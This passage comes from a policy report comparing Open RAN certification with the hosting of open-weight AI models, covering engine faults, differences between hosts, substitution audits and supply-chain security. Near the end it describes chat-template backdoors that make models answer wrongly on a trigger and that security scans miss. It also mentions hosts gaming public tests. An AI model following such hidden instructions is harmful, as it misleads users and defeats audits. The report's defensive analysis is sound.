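To find out why, the engineer ran the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface that does not apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault lay in how vLLM used the template. Kimi's template code takes an argument that makes it end the prompt with a marker opening the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the arguments that a model's code names explicitly. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all for extra arguments, so vLLM dropped it without warning, and the prompt ended after the user's message without the marker. Moonshot changed its files to name the argument, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM so that it would pass standard template arguments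 to code that accepts them through a catch-all.

A smaller group of failures involved conversations with earlier tool calls, where one message had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into its internal format, a list with one empty item. Moonshot had written the template to handle plain text, so the template copied the list, including its brackets, into the prompt. Moonshot revised the template to accept both forms.

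The third fault was in the parser. In Kimi's documented format, every tool call has an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes produced just "search:2". vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop to find the tool's name. If there was no full stop, it raised an error and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to imitate identifiers in the conversation history, which may have come from a different system. Their own service avoids the problem by rewriting old identifiers before they reach the model, and they recommended that other hosts do the same.

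After Moonshot's fixes, the model on vLLM attempted 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid, according to the final results table (the accompanying text gives 971). The number of attempts was now about right, but nearly a quarter were invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model's output to tokens that fit the declared tools. Moonshot did not include the Enforcer in the release, and vLLM had no equivalent, although the two teams were working to add one.

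Moonshot released Kimi K2's weights openly, but not the full system that produced its impressive tool-calling record. That system also included an identifier rewriter and the Enforcer, so anyone who downloaded the weights and expected them to match Moonshot's service was comparing them with a larger product.

It is also hard to assign fault for the 218. vLLM's rule about arguments was a deliberate security measure, and Moonshot's catch-all worked with its own tools. No shared document required vLLM to pass the argument or Moonshot to name it. The only relevant written rule was the format of the identifiers, and the model's own output broke it.

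### The same model at different hosts

In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared 11 hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 30 questions of a mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts had a median score of 93.3% (28 questions). Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7% (11 questions). CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its score is weak evidence about hosts that offer the original.

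A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's setting for reasoning effort. Every request ran at medium, even when the customer had asked for high. Microsoft updated the software, and by August 20 Azure was also at 93.3%.

A year later the gaps had not closed. Artificial Analysis (2026) began to compare hosts with a reference, its own deployment of each model's official weights. On a tool-calling test with gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% compared with the reference's 37%, because hosts parse and format tool calls differently. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 set output limits so low that they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The most restrictive hosts scored no more than half as well as the reference on a set of hard science questions. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference to within the margin of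 error, so a competent host can evidently reproduce a model's behaviour.

These comparisons show how far hosts differ, but fully separating the causes requires control of the whole chain. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and on a reference implementation. They kept the hardware, numerical precision and requested settings the same, and applied each chat template themselves.

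The engine still mattered, sometimes a great deal. A small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference software and 61.9% with the engine Ollama, the largest gap in the study. Most of the gap came from two defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the prompt even with the option that should have left the prompt unchanged, and removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a mild repetition penalty, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they presumably overlap. Reasoning through a mathematics problem involves much legitimate repetition, which may be why such a small penalty lowered the score so much.

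The three Qwen models in the study were less sensitive, and their scores on the same problems varied by less than half a point across all the software. A deployer who had tested an engine only with Qwen could easily make the mistake of assuming it was harmless for other models too.

With the defaults corrected, a smaller source of variation remained. Computers round numbers when adding, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and engines reorder them to save time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then change too. One such optimisation, prefix caching, reuses earlier work on the start of a prompt. When Pape and colleagues switched it off, the DeepSeek model gained 3.5 points (seven answers) on a 198-question science test with Ollama and lost half a point (one answer) with llama.cpp.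 They found no optimisation that consistently helped or hurt.

The engine can affect safety as well as accuracy. The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A developer's safety results may therefore not hold for a host that uses a different engine.

Customers tend to suspect quantisation first, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that an outside audit could tell a 4-bit copy from a 16-bit original, though only with suitable prompts and more easily for some models than others. A host serving a model at low precision has not necessarily reduced the precision itself, since OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at about four bits. A host's stated precision is also a poor guide to how closely it matches the original. *Ventor-QTest*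 (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. All six differed measurably on a set of 12 short prompts, but the one labelled as 8-bit differed least.

### Has the host swapped the model?

Undisclosed substitution is a more serious charge, because the customer pays for one model and gets another. The strongest evidence for it comes from a different market, that of resellers who offer unofficial access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed a test designed to identify the model behind them. Accuracy on a medical exam fell from 84% with Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 37% with the resellers' versions. But six of the eight models in the study were proprietary ones from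 OpenAI and Google, and most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified were individuals who did not disclose who they were. It would be unfair to assume that an established company hosting open weights does the same.

Open weights also make this kind of fraud easier to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) describes an audit that runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the host's replies would be if that model had written it. A few very surprising replies in an otherwise normal batch suggest that another model wrote them. In simulations where a host sent a tenth of requests to a substitute model, 200 requests were usually enough to detect the fraud. The audit cost less than 16 US cents and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Only the developer could run it on a closed model.

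Honest hosts also differ from one another, which complicates audits. Mei and colleagues examined 36 endpoints for two models and had to set ten aside as special cases. Of these, eight served 4-bit weights, six ignored the customer's requested temperature, and two added their own system prompt (some did more than one). Even the developer of one model penalized tokens that had already appeared when serving it. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the audit's calibration, 27% of simulated audits of short replies flagged the developer's genuine model as a fake.

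This variation can also hide a dishonest swap of one model for another. The audit almost never detected the swap in longer replies when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's platform. This is probably also the swap customers would be least likely to notice.

### Which arrangement makes faults harder to find?

Open RAN engineers can check messages against a published specification. At SONIC Labs, such a check showed which product had sent a made-up cell identity. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 had no specification for the template, and could only tell that a prompt was wrong by comparing it with one that worked.

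But the Kimi engineer had access to the parts and could remove vLLM's template step from the chain, read the exact text that went into the model and examine the code on both sides. This access let one person find three faults between two organisations' products, although explaining the third took Moonshot's help. The F1 experiment also relied on public source code. In both cases open internals did more than a standard to reveal the cause, though two cases are not many.

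A standard is more useful for deciding who has to make the repair. Moonshot and vLLM fixed their parts because they wanted the combination to work. If either had refused, the other could not have pointed to a requirement. Operators face the same problem whenever the specifications leave something out, as they did with F1 speeds, but in AI most of the chain has no specification.

A short common specification could easily fill part of this gap by defining which arguments every template must name and how an engine should represent an empty message. It would probably leave output limits and default penalties to the host, much as the O-RAN Alliance leaves timing windows to suppliers. It could not require identical numerical results without a large loss of speed, because the optimisations that make engines fast also cause their results to differ.

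Being able to rerun the weights is valuable, but cost is one limit. Moonshot's own guide, cited by Wu and colleagues, gives 16 high-end graphics processors as the smallest set-up for Kimi K2 with long inputs, and the housing association is not going to buy those to investigate one wrong notice period.

A rerun also does not exactly repeat the original event. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the number of requests an engine handles together, the number of processors and the processor model can all change a reply. If the association reran the tenant's question and got the right answer, this would not prove that the host's set-up had caused the wrong one. The association would need many runs, and would need to know which details of the host's set-up to copy. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists such details for each reference deployment, including the processors,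 the engine, the numerical precision and the parser. One recent model, Meta's Muse Spark Open, also needed a correction to the engine's parser.

A host's customer rarely has this information. Pape and colleagues recommend that hosts attach to each reply an identifier that changes whenever the underlying system does. Without one, the customer can show that a host's output differs from the reference but, as Wu and colleagues point out, cannot prove from the text alone which component changed.

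Finding faults is probably easier than in Open RAN for a deployer that runs the whole chain itself and has the skill to examine each part. It is harder for a deployer that rents, because that deployer has neither a specification for the hidden steps nor access to them. Outsiders could see that Azure's score was low in August 2025, but someone at Microsoft had to confirm the reason. Amazon's score fell from 83.3% to 80% between the two sets of results that month, and Willison had no explanation for the drop.

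## Testing and certifying combinations of parts

Two products can comply with a specification and still not work together, and much of an open-weight system has no specification to comply with, so someone has to build the combination and test it. The mobile industry has laboratories, common test procedures and awards for this purpose. AI has no settled scheme, but in April 2026 Moonshot published a set of tests for the companies that host its models.

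### Awards for one part, a pair and a system

The O-RAN Alliance writes the test procedures and leaves the testing to independent laboratories, which it calls Open Testing and Integration Centres. The O-RAN Alliance's *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC) and O-RAN Certification* (2023) describes the awards that these centres can issue:

- A certificate goes to a single product that passes conformance tests on one or more of its interfaces, such as a radio unit's open fronthaul.
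- An interoperability badge goes to two products that pass tests together over a particular interface. Both receive it.
- An end-to-end badge goes to every product in a system that, as a whole, meets minimum requirements for functionality and security. The tests may also give an indication of performance.

Vendor-neutral organisations in the Alliance can apply to host a centre, and each centre decides which services to offer. By April 2024 there were 19 centres, according to the O-RAN Alliance (2024), up from 11 a year earlier.

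In 2023 the awards covered only part of the network. A radio unit or distributed unit could earn a certificate for its open fronthaul, but a central unit could earn one only as part of a combined product. No award covered the controller or its E2 interface, where SONIC Labs found many faults. According to the O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), the latest procedures add a security certificate for radio units.

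For each award, the centre produces a summary, a detailed test report and raw measurements such as logs and captured packets. A public catalogue lists the companies and products. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Certification and Badging Program* requires a centre to give the reports to any operator in the Alliance that asks for them. Anyone else needs permission from the centre and from every vendor in the test. An operator with a fault can therefore find out what its suppliers' products did in the laboratory, but the scheme gives a regulator or an affected subscriber no right to the same evidence.

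### What an award leaves open

A vendor can put the award's logo on its product and in its advertising. The logo for a pair test reads "interoperable", but the test established only that the product worked with one partner over one interface. A buyer who plans to pair it with a different product learns much less than the word suggests.

The Alliance tells vendors they can "test once and deploy many", but it also warns operators not to substitute an award for their own tests. The warning is the better guide, judging by a 2024 workshop where participants listed what operators would still test in their own laboratories. The list, published in *IORS 2024* (2024) by the US telecoms agency NTIA, included software upgrades, heavy loads, connections to the core network and conflicts between applications on the controller.

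Software versions are one reason for the caution. The Alliance's overview describes an award to a "product" without stating whether the award remains valid after a software update. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Testing* (2025), a white paper giving its contributors' views rather than the Alliance's, adds that some laboratories may test development code with certain features disabled. The version that received the badge might then never go on sale. An operator would need to compare the version in the test report with the one its supplier delivered.

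In its principles for Open RAN certification, the Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT), a group of governments, says that updates to software, firmware or computing hardware may require recertification, particularly when they are large. It leaves industry to decide which updates require it, based on risk, past data and several other criteria.

The tests change too. SONIC Labs used version 12 of the fronthaul interoperability tests, from October 2024, and by July 2026 the Alliance had reached version 16. The fronthaul specification released that month also made a mandatory feature optional for radio units that use a particular beam-steering method. A radio unit could now comply without a feature that a distributed unit designed for the older specification might still depend on.

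Two laboratories may also disagree about the same product. Participants at the NTIA workshop rated the repeatability of conformance tests at about 2 to 4 out of 10, and thought that end-to-end tests were not yet repeatable. These were opinions from one event two years ago, but some of the participants run such laboratories. The participants blamed vague test specifications and differences in equipment and settings. They also asked what should happen when laboratories get different results, and whether the laboratories would simply "agree to disagree". GCOT wants accredited laboratories whose results others can reproduce, but it noted that nobody had yet defined the criteria for accrediting them.

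The overview also contains no promise to an operator whose certified equipment fails. Under it, the host of a centre is "fully responsible" for the activities there, but that is different from being liable for the products. A centre's contract with its client may promise more. But since the Alliance tells operators to run their own tests, it probably expects them to bear the risk if they don't.

### Counting the combinations

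The number of possible combinations limits what any laboratory can test. In an illustrative market with five radio units, four distributed units, three central units and two near-real-time controllers, an operator could assemble 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 different systems. The number of pairs that share an interface is smaller.

| Interface | Pairings | Pairings that one new distributed-unit release reopens |
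|---|---:|---:|
| Open fronthaul: radio unit and distributed unit | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 |
| F1: distributed unit and central unit | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 |
| E2: distributed unit and controller | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 |
| E2: central unit and controller | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 10 |

One supplier's update thus puts ten test results in doubt, along with the 30 complete systems that could include its product. If operators keep two versions of every product in service, the number of pairings rises fourfold, from 46 to 184, and the number of complete systems rises 16-fold, from 120 to 1,920.

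Much of this testing is still manual. Ganiyu, Gajjar and Shah (2025), in *AI5GTest*, explain that testers look up the expected sequence of messages in several specifications and compare it with what they captured, which can take several hours per test case. Mehran and colleagues published fronthaul results for two systems, each of which passed six test cases. If we assume six cases per pairing, four hours per case and no failures, the ten reopened pairings would take one engineer 240 hours, or six working weeks. All 46 would take about 28 weeks.

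SONIC Labs opened in 2021, and by May 2025 it had tested 47 systems built from the products of 21 vendors, or roughly one a month. That is a lot of work for one laboratory, but 47 systems would be only 39% of the 120 possible in the much smaller illustrative market. Most combinations have no buyer, though, so a laboratory can concentrate on those that do instead of testing every one.

The work is also getting faster. In October 2026 Mark Reudink of Battelle, a US research organisation, said that integrating active antenna units (radio units with built-in antennas) had gone from taking months to taking weeks. He credits more mature vendor software and testing platforms (Tomás, 2026, *Open RAN's AI era puts interoperability and testing in focus*). One organisation's experience may not be typical, however, and even at three weeks each, one team working through the 20 fronthaul pairings in turn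 would need more than a year.

Joint test events let laboratories share the work of testing. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Fall 2025 Showcased Continued Evolution of Advanced Use Cases* (2025) reports that the autumn 2025 event involved 64 organisations in 19 laboratories. The Alliance's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Spring 2026* (2026) reports 31 organisations in nine laboratories at the next event, but two events are too few to establish a decline.

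Automation might help more. Ganiyu and colleagues built a system that uses language models to work out the expected messages, check the captured ones and suggest causes of failure, in less than an hour per test case. They tried the checking stage on 12 real test cases, but the open-source network they used did not split the radio unit from the distributed unit, so they have not yet tested the system on the fronthaul faults that come from mixing suppliers. Automated tests also need constant maintenance because they have to keep pace with the specifications (Abdalla and Marojevic, 2026, *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Testing and Automation*).

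### Why passing every pair is not enough

Three products can pass every test in pairs and still fail together, so testing the 46 pairings does not show that all 120 systems will work.

Suppose a controller can use version 1 or version 2 of the measurement specification, but only one at a time. The distributed unit supports only version 1, and the central unit supports only version 2. The controller passes testing with the distributed unit when set to version 1, and with the central unit when set to version 2. The two units also pass with each other, because they do not use this specification between themselves. All three pairs therefore earn badges, but no controller setting lets all three products work together.

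Load can have a similar effect. A distributed unit and a central unit might each perform well in a pair test that simulates the rest of the network, then run short of processing power when they share a server. The O-RAN Alliance's testing white paper warns that when a complete system falls short of its expected capacity, it may be hard to determine which product or configuration file is responsible. The paper also says it is impossible to write a broadly applicable pass-or-fail test for applications on the controller, because there are no minimum performance requirements and each developer may design an application on different principles.

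An end-to-end badge addresses this problem by testing the assembled system. But this black-box test can reveal a fault without showing which part caused it. It also covers only one of the 120 possible systems.

Even then, a pass applies only to the conditions tested. One of the two systems in Mehran and colleagues' fronthaul results synchronised its radio unit's clock through the network, and the other did so directly from the distributed unit. SONIC Labs tested each system only with its own clock arrangement, and did not test the fronthaul's management functions on either. These choices were sensible for a laboratory with limited time, but an operator that wanted to change the clock arrangement would have to test the system again.

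### Moonshot's tests for hosts

After Moonshot released its Kimi K2 Thinking model, users kept reporting benchmark scores that looked wrong. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot began enforcing the right settings on its own service, but then found that other hosts' results differed widely from its own. It was concerned that users could not tell whether poor results came from the model itself or from the way it was run.

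The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier accompanied the release of the K2.6 model. It consists of six checks.

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host correctly enforces limits on settings such as temperature; a host must pass before it continues |
| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares varied images correctly for the model |
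| AIME2025 | Long mathematical answers, which can expose damage from quantisation and errors in the engine's memory of earlier text |
| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when it should and in the right form |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks in which the model works as an agent |

Moonshot ran the whole sequence in about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or about 240 processor-hours. No engineer has to be involved for most of that time. Outsiders can run five of the checks, but Moonshot has not released the coding check because it depends on a separate protected environment.

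The tool check measures agreement with Moonshot's own service, using a score called F1. If Moonshot's service calls a tool on R requests, the host does so on H requests, and both do so on B of the same requests, then:

F1 = 2B ÷ (R + H)

The F1 score is 1 if the two services call tools on exactly the same requests and 0 if they never call tools on the same request. In the first vLLM run, before the repairs, the model attempted 248 tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. Even if each of the 248 had been on a separate request where Moonshot's service also called a tool, F1 could not have exceeded 0.32. A score this low shows immediately that something is wrong, but not that a missing marker in the prompt caused it.

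For the other benchmarks, a laboratory has to decide how large a difference matters. Moonshot's service scored 98.4% on AIME2025, averaged over 32 attempts at each of the 30 questions, or 960 attempts in total. With that many attempts, chance alone would typically move the score by no more than about 0.4 percentage points. With one attempt per question, it could typically move the score by as much as 2.3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a host's score of 96% over 960 attempts. But Moonshot's announcement gives reference scores without stating how far below them a host may fall and still pass.

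Moonshot also promised to give hosts early access to new models, so they can find faults before customers do, and to publish a leaderboard comparing hosts. Both could make the tests more useful. Moonshot is working with the makers of three inference engines to fix faults at their source. If vLLM's maintainers fix a fault, every host that uses vLLM can install the repair. This is an advantage over Open RAN, where each supplier maintains its own closed product.

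Moonshot has a conflict of interest, since it sells access to the same models as the hosts it judges. There is no evidence that it has marked anyone unfairly. But it compares hosts with its own service, so that service cannot fail the test. If the service called a tool unnecessarily, a host that correctly didn't call it would lose marks.

The six checks also measure fidelity rather than safety, so none of them tests whether the model refuses a dangerous request or resists a jailbreak. A host that perfectly reproduced an unsafe model would pass, and a host whose engine made the model easier to jailbreak might pass too, if its mathematics and tool calls were sound.

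A dishonest host could also cheat by recognising the known questions in the public checks and sending them to a better version of the model than its customers normally get. Participants at the NTIA workshop included "intentional gaming" among the causes of unreliable results, and thought certification authorities had to protect against it. Gaming is harder to prevent when the developer publishes the test in full.

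### What a neutral AI test centre could certify

The Alliance's awards suggest what a neutral centre could offer for AI. The counterparts below are inferences.

| Open RAN award | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for one product | A host's interface, checked against a written format such as Open Responses | Correct form reveals little about the model's behaviour |
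| Badge for a pair | One exact copy of the weights on one version of an engine, compared with a reference deployment | Someone must choose the reference and the acceptable difference |
| End-to-end badge | A deployer's complete system, with its tools and documents | Every deployer's system is different |

The pair test is probably the best place to start. A certificate would have to identify the weights, numerical precision, engine version, template, parser, sampling settings and type of processor, and it should lapse when any of them changes. Pape and colleagues want hosts to attach an identifier to each reply. The certificate could list the identifier for the combination the centre tested, and a customer could check whether current replies still carried it. The customer would have to trust the host to update the identifier whenever the combination changed, or rely on occasional audits.

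Version changes would be easier to manage in a testing scheme for open-weight AI than in Open RAN. A laboratory can test a host over the internet, without waiting for a supplier to ship a radio, and can repeat the test overnight. If a new engine version requires ten pairings to be retested, the cost is mainly computing time. Large models would still be expensive to test, and the testing centre would need to maintain a reference deployment of each.

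The same combination would need separate safety tests, since the choice of engine can affect how easily a model is jailbroken. A centre could run a fixed set of harmful requests on both the reference and the host's service, then report how often each complied and how far the host departed from the reference. The compliance rates would be needed because a host could faithfully reproduce an unsafe model.

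The end-to-end test is harder to standardise, but it matters most to the tenant who was given the wrong notice period. Even if a host reproduced the model perfectly, the tenant could still get a wrong answer because the housing association supplied an out-of-date tenancy handbook. Some faults also appear only when several parts interact. One of the vLLM faults depended on identifiers left in the conversation history, so a test using a conversation without them might never have found it.

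No central laboratory could test every deployer's assistant. The association could write 50 questions about its own tenancies, have a housing lawyer decide the correct answers, and rerun the test whenever the host or the handbook changed. The Alliance expects roughly the same of operators after their suppliers have earned a badge, though the association's test would not amount to certification.

### Who could run one

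In Open RAN, different organisations write the tests, run them and buy the products. Moonshot writes and runs its tests itself, and it competes with the companies it tests. An AI testing scheme could separate these roles as Open RAN does without setting up similar laboratories.

Open RAN offers several models for funding and running tests. SONIC Labs is government-funded and led by Digital Catapult, a British innovation organisation, and the regulator Ofcom. In the United States, AT&T and Verizon host one publicly funded testing programme, and the test-equipment maker VIAVI hosts another. An operator's laboratory may charge suppliers nothing but may admit only companies the operator already deals with. An independent laboratory can admit everyone but has to charge fees. GCOT is concerned about the burden on small companies and suggests subsidies, automation and simpler certificates for small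 networks. The same concern would apply to a small AI host or an unpaid engine project.

Artificial Analysis already does much of what this testing would require, since it builds reference deployments and compares hosts with them. It is a private company, so a formal role would require rules about who pays it and how a host could challenge a result. The outside organisations that checked Apertus before its release are another precedent, though they examined the developer's weights and not every service that later ran them.

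The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both evaluate AI models, particularly for security and dangerous capabilities. They would be well placed to design safety tests for hosted models. But results from a government's own machines would not apply to a host with a different engine and settings, and neither institute could easily keep track of every combination on the market.

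GCOT thinks that industry, rather than government, should develop and run certification for Open RAN. It would let governments fund laboratories, scrutinise the process and require certified products in public purchases. This division of roles also seems reasonable for AI, at least for fidelity tests. Safety tests are harder to leave to industry, because the people at risk are often neither the supplier nor the buyer, and an industry scheme might give them little weight.

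A neutral centre would also need to check hosts without warning. The statistical audits that test whether a host serves the model it names could do some of this checking. Mei and colleagues' audits cost less than 16 cents each, so a centre could check 36 services every day for a year for about $2,100, not counting staff. Auditing larger models would cost more. The requests would have to resemble ordinary customers' questions, or a dishonest host might spot them.

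The greatest obstacle may be a lack of demand. GCOT argues that certification can succeed only if buyers require it. Open RAN began with an alliance of large buyers, but AI deployers have no similar alliance. A housing association that rents a few dollars' worth of computing a day cannot dictate terms to a host, though a government department or a large bank could. If one of these larger buyers required a current certificate before buying, hosts would have a reason to pay for the tests, and the housing association could choose from the same public list.

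## Security weaknesses that arise between suppliers

Interoperability tests mostly check that products work together when each behaves as its supplier intended. An attacker tries to make a product behave differently, so a combination can pass these tests and still be easy to attack. Three kinds of weakness tend to grow with the number of suppliers: newly exposed interfaces, security settings that differ between products, and third-party components that many products share.

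### Interfaces, settings and shared components

A supplier that makes a whole base station can secure the link inside it with one software update. Open RAN publishes the specification for that link and adds other links, such as E2 and the connections that manage the cloud platform. An attacker who reaches one of these links may be able to read, alter or block the data it carries.

The maker of a distributed unit controls only one end of the fronthaul. It can encrypt its messages only if the radio unit can decrypt them, and it does not control the cables and switches in between. It also has little basis for judging the instructions its product receives. The made-up cell identities at SONIC Labs were programmers' mistakes, but a deliberately false message could look just as valid, and often only the operator would know what it should have contained.

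Differences in settings matter because many protections work only if both sides use them. Suppose a specification makes a protection optional and 70% of products include it. If suppliers choose independently, two connected products will both have it 49% of the time, and all the products in a chain of four will have it 24% of the time. Every supplier in the chain complies with the specification, and those that included the protection cannot make the others add it. When two products cannot connect during integration with a protection switched on, the quickest fix is to switch it off, and it stays off unless someone remembers to switch it back on.

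Shared components are harder to see. Suppliers build their products partly from the same operating systems, libraries and open-source code, so an operator that buys from three suppliers for safety may get the same flaw from all three. The maintainers of a shared component can repair it but often don't know who uses it. Each supplier can update only its own product and may be unable to examine the component, as some contestants in the US integration contests were. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would help if every supplier provided one and the operator compared them.

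### What governments found

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned one of the first official assessments of Open RAN's risks from the Barkhausen Institut, a research institute in Dresden. In *Open-RAN Risikoanalyse*, Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2021) analysed only the specifications, not a running network. Because the specifications left many protections optional, the researchers rated the risks twice, first assuming that suppliers implemented none of the optional measures (the worst case) and then that they implemented all of them (the best case).

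BSI's *5GRAN Risk Analysis* considers five attackers: an outsider, a 5G user, an insider, the company running the cloud platform and the operator of the RAN itself. For each, it assesses the harm to users, to the network operator and to the state. Its protection goals include accountability, confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy.

The study found medium to high risks in many interfaces and components. This did not surprise Köpsell and colleagues, because the O-RAN Alliance had not designed its specifications around security from the start or tried to minimise how much the parties had to trust one another. They urged the Alliance to add protections immediately and avoid the "security debacle" that they thought had accompanied the 3GPP standards.

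According to BSI's *Open RAN Risk Analysis and way forward* (2022), the researchers also applied the study's best and worst cases to the 3GPP standards, which conventional equipment follows. So the study does not show that a closed base station is safe. It shows how much the specifications left to suppliers' choices, but not how secure any particular Open RAN product was in 2021, because a supplier could always do more than the specifications required. In a single-supplier network, one company makes those choices for the whole base station, whereas in a mixed one several companies make them separately and perhaps nobody checks how they combine.

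BSI wanted the Alliance to make optional protections mandatory, forbid outdated encryption methods and set finer limits on each user's access. It also wanted the specifications to account for the possibility that the cloud operator is untrustworthy. The last recommendation applies readily to hosts of open-weight models.

The European Union's assessment followed in May 2022. Member states had already assessed the risks of 5G together and decided to add an in-depth analysis of Open RAN, according to the European Commission's *Report on the cybersecurity of Open RAN* page. They concluded that Open RAN would worsen several risks in the short term because it made networks more complex. aconium's *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* says these risks include more entry points for attackers and a higher chance of misconfiguration. It also lists benefits that the member states expected, including less dependence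 on one supplier, better visibility of the network and fewer human errors through automation.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Report on Open RAN Security concerning the Cybersecurity of 5G networks*, the member states wanted authorities to scrutinise and regulate operators' large-scale plans, improve controls such as authentication, and assess the risks of individual suppliers, but did not recommend a ban. Scrutinising operators' plans gives a regulator a view of the whole combination of parts, which no supplier has.

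In September 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations*, written by a panel of government and industry experts. The report reviews the architecture and recommends practices, but does not score risks as the German study did. The panel's concerns included managing several suppliers, the open fronthaul, applications on the controller and open-source code. The panel also pointed out that some of these problems affect any network that runs as software on a cloud platform, so an operator would still face them with a single supplier's cloud-based product.

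The Quad countries (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) produced another assessment. Its method covers threats, their severity and who is responsible for each mitigation. Assigning responsibility matters in a mixed network because each supplier could otherwise assume that the remedy is another's job.

### What the Alliance has required since

The Alliance has done a good deal of security work since the German study. It upgraded its security focus group to a full working group in 2022, according to *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026). The group maintains a catalogue of threats and advocates a "zero trust" design, in which no part trusts another merely because both are on the same network.

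The group's specifications now require suppliers to support encryption and authentication on the main management and control interfaces, but leave encryption optional for the fronthaul's time-critical traffic. That is understandable, since encryption takes time and fronthaul deadlines are tight, but it means that protection of the busiest new interface depends on what each pair of suppliers offers. Even a mandatory protection may do nothing in practice, because suppliers only have to support encryption and the operator still has to switch it on.

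In March 2026, *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) described the security of Open RAN as under-researched and still called for standard security protocols across all the components. A study by Villa and colleagues, published that September, gives some idea of where research is missing. They combined the Alliance's threat catalogue, 35 academic papers, open-source projects and public vulnerability records in one database, with more than 350 entries and 1,250 links between them. They could then look for parts with many listed threats but few practical experiments.

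The specifications list dozens of threats each for the distributed unit, the cloud platform and the network management system, but the database shows little or no experimental work on these parts. Suppliers may have run private tests that the database would not show, but an operator cannot rely on tests it has not seen. Of the three parts, the distributed unit is the one that has to work with other suppliers' equipment on both sides.

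### Does openness help the defenders?

A group of European operators responded to the official warnings in a security paper, the Open RAN MoU (2022). It accepts that open and cloud-based designs give attackers more targets, but argues that open interfaces will also bring more scrutiny and let operators buy security products from any compliant supplier instead of waiting for one company. Liang and Zhang add that an operator can isolate or patch one faulty component without overhauling the system, and can run its own attack-detection software on the controller.

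There is evidence for more scrutiny, but it comes mostly from open code. Villa and colleagues collected publicly recorded vulnerabilities in open-source Open RAN software. Research papers had found 20 of them, 18 by fuzzing, a method that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Of the 21 weaknesses linked to the recorded vulnerabilities, 11 were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Outsiders can find flaws when they have something to test, and the published interfaces show what a well-formed message looks like. But most commercial suppliers keep their code closed, and anyone who wants to fuzz a commercial distributed unit has to obtain one first.

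The ability to replace a weak supplier quickly is a more doubtful benefit, although Britain's slow removal of Huawei equipment suggests it would be valuable. A replacement has to work with everything around it, which in the illustrative market used earlier would mean ten pair tests for one new distributed unit. An operator that has already done this testing for one or two alternative suppliers can switch to them quickly. Otherwise, the open interface allows a switch, but the operator still faces a long integration project. Replacing a supplier also doesn't remove a shared flaw if the new supplier uses the same component as the old one.

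The operators' argument is therefore strongest for patching and monitoring, where one part can change while the parts around it stay the same. It is weakest when an operator has never paid to test an alternative.

### Tampered parts in open-weight systems

All three kinds of weakness have counterparts in open-weight AI. The text that the chat template builds is an exposed interface, since anyone who redistributes a model can change the template. Settings differ between hosts, and Pape and colleagues found that the choice of engine alone can make a model easier to jailbreak. Shared components are also common, since a popular model's weights are reused in thousands of derivatives and a popular engine runs at many hosts.

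Deliberate tampering by someone in the supply chain is a larger worry than accident. Researchers have demonstrated such tampering with three of the most freely circulated parts. Their experiments show that it is possible and hard to notice, but not how common it is.

Chat templates may be the most neglected part. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates with 18 models and four inference engines, without changing the weights. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the attacker's chosen trigger conditions were met. They measured no loss when those conditions were absent, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the tampering. The automatic security scans on the largest site for sharing open-weight models missed every altered template.

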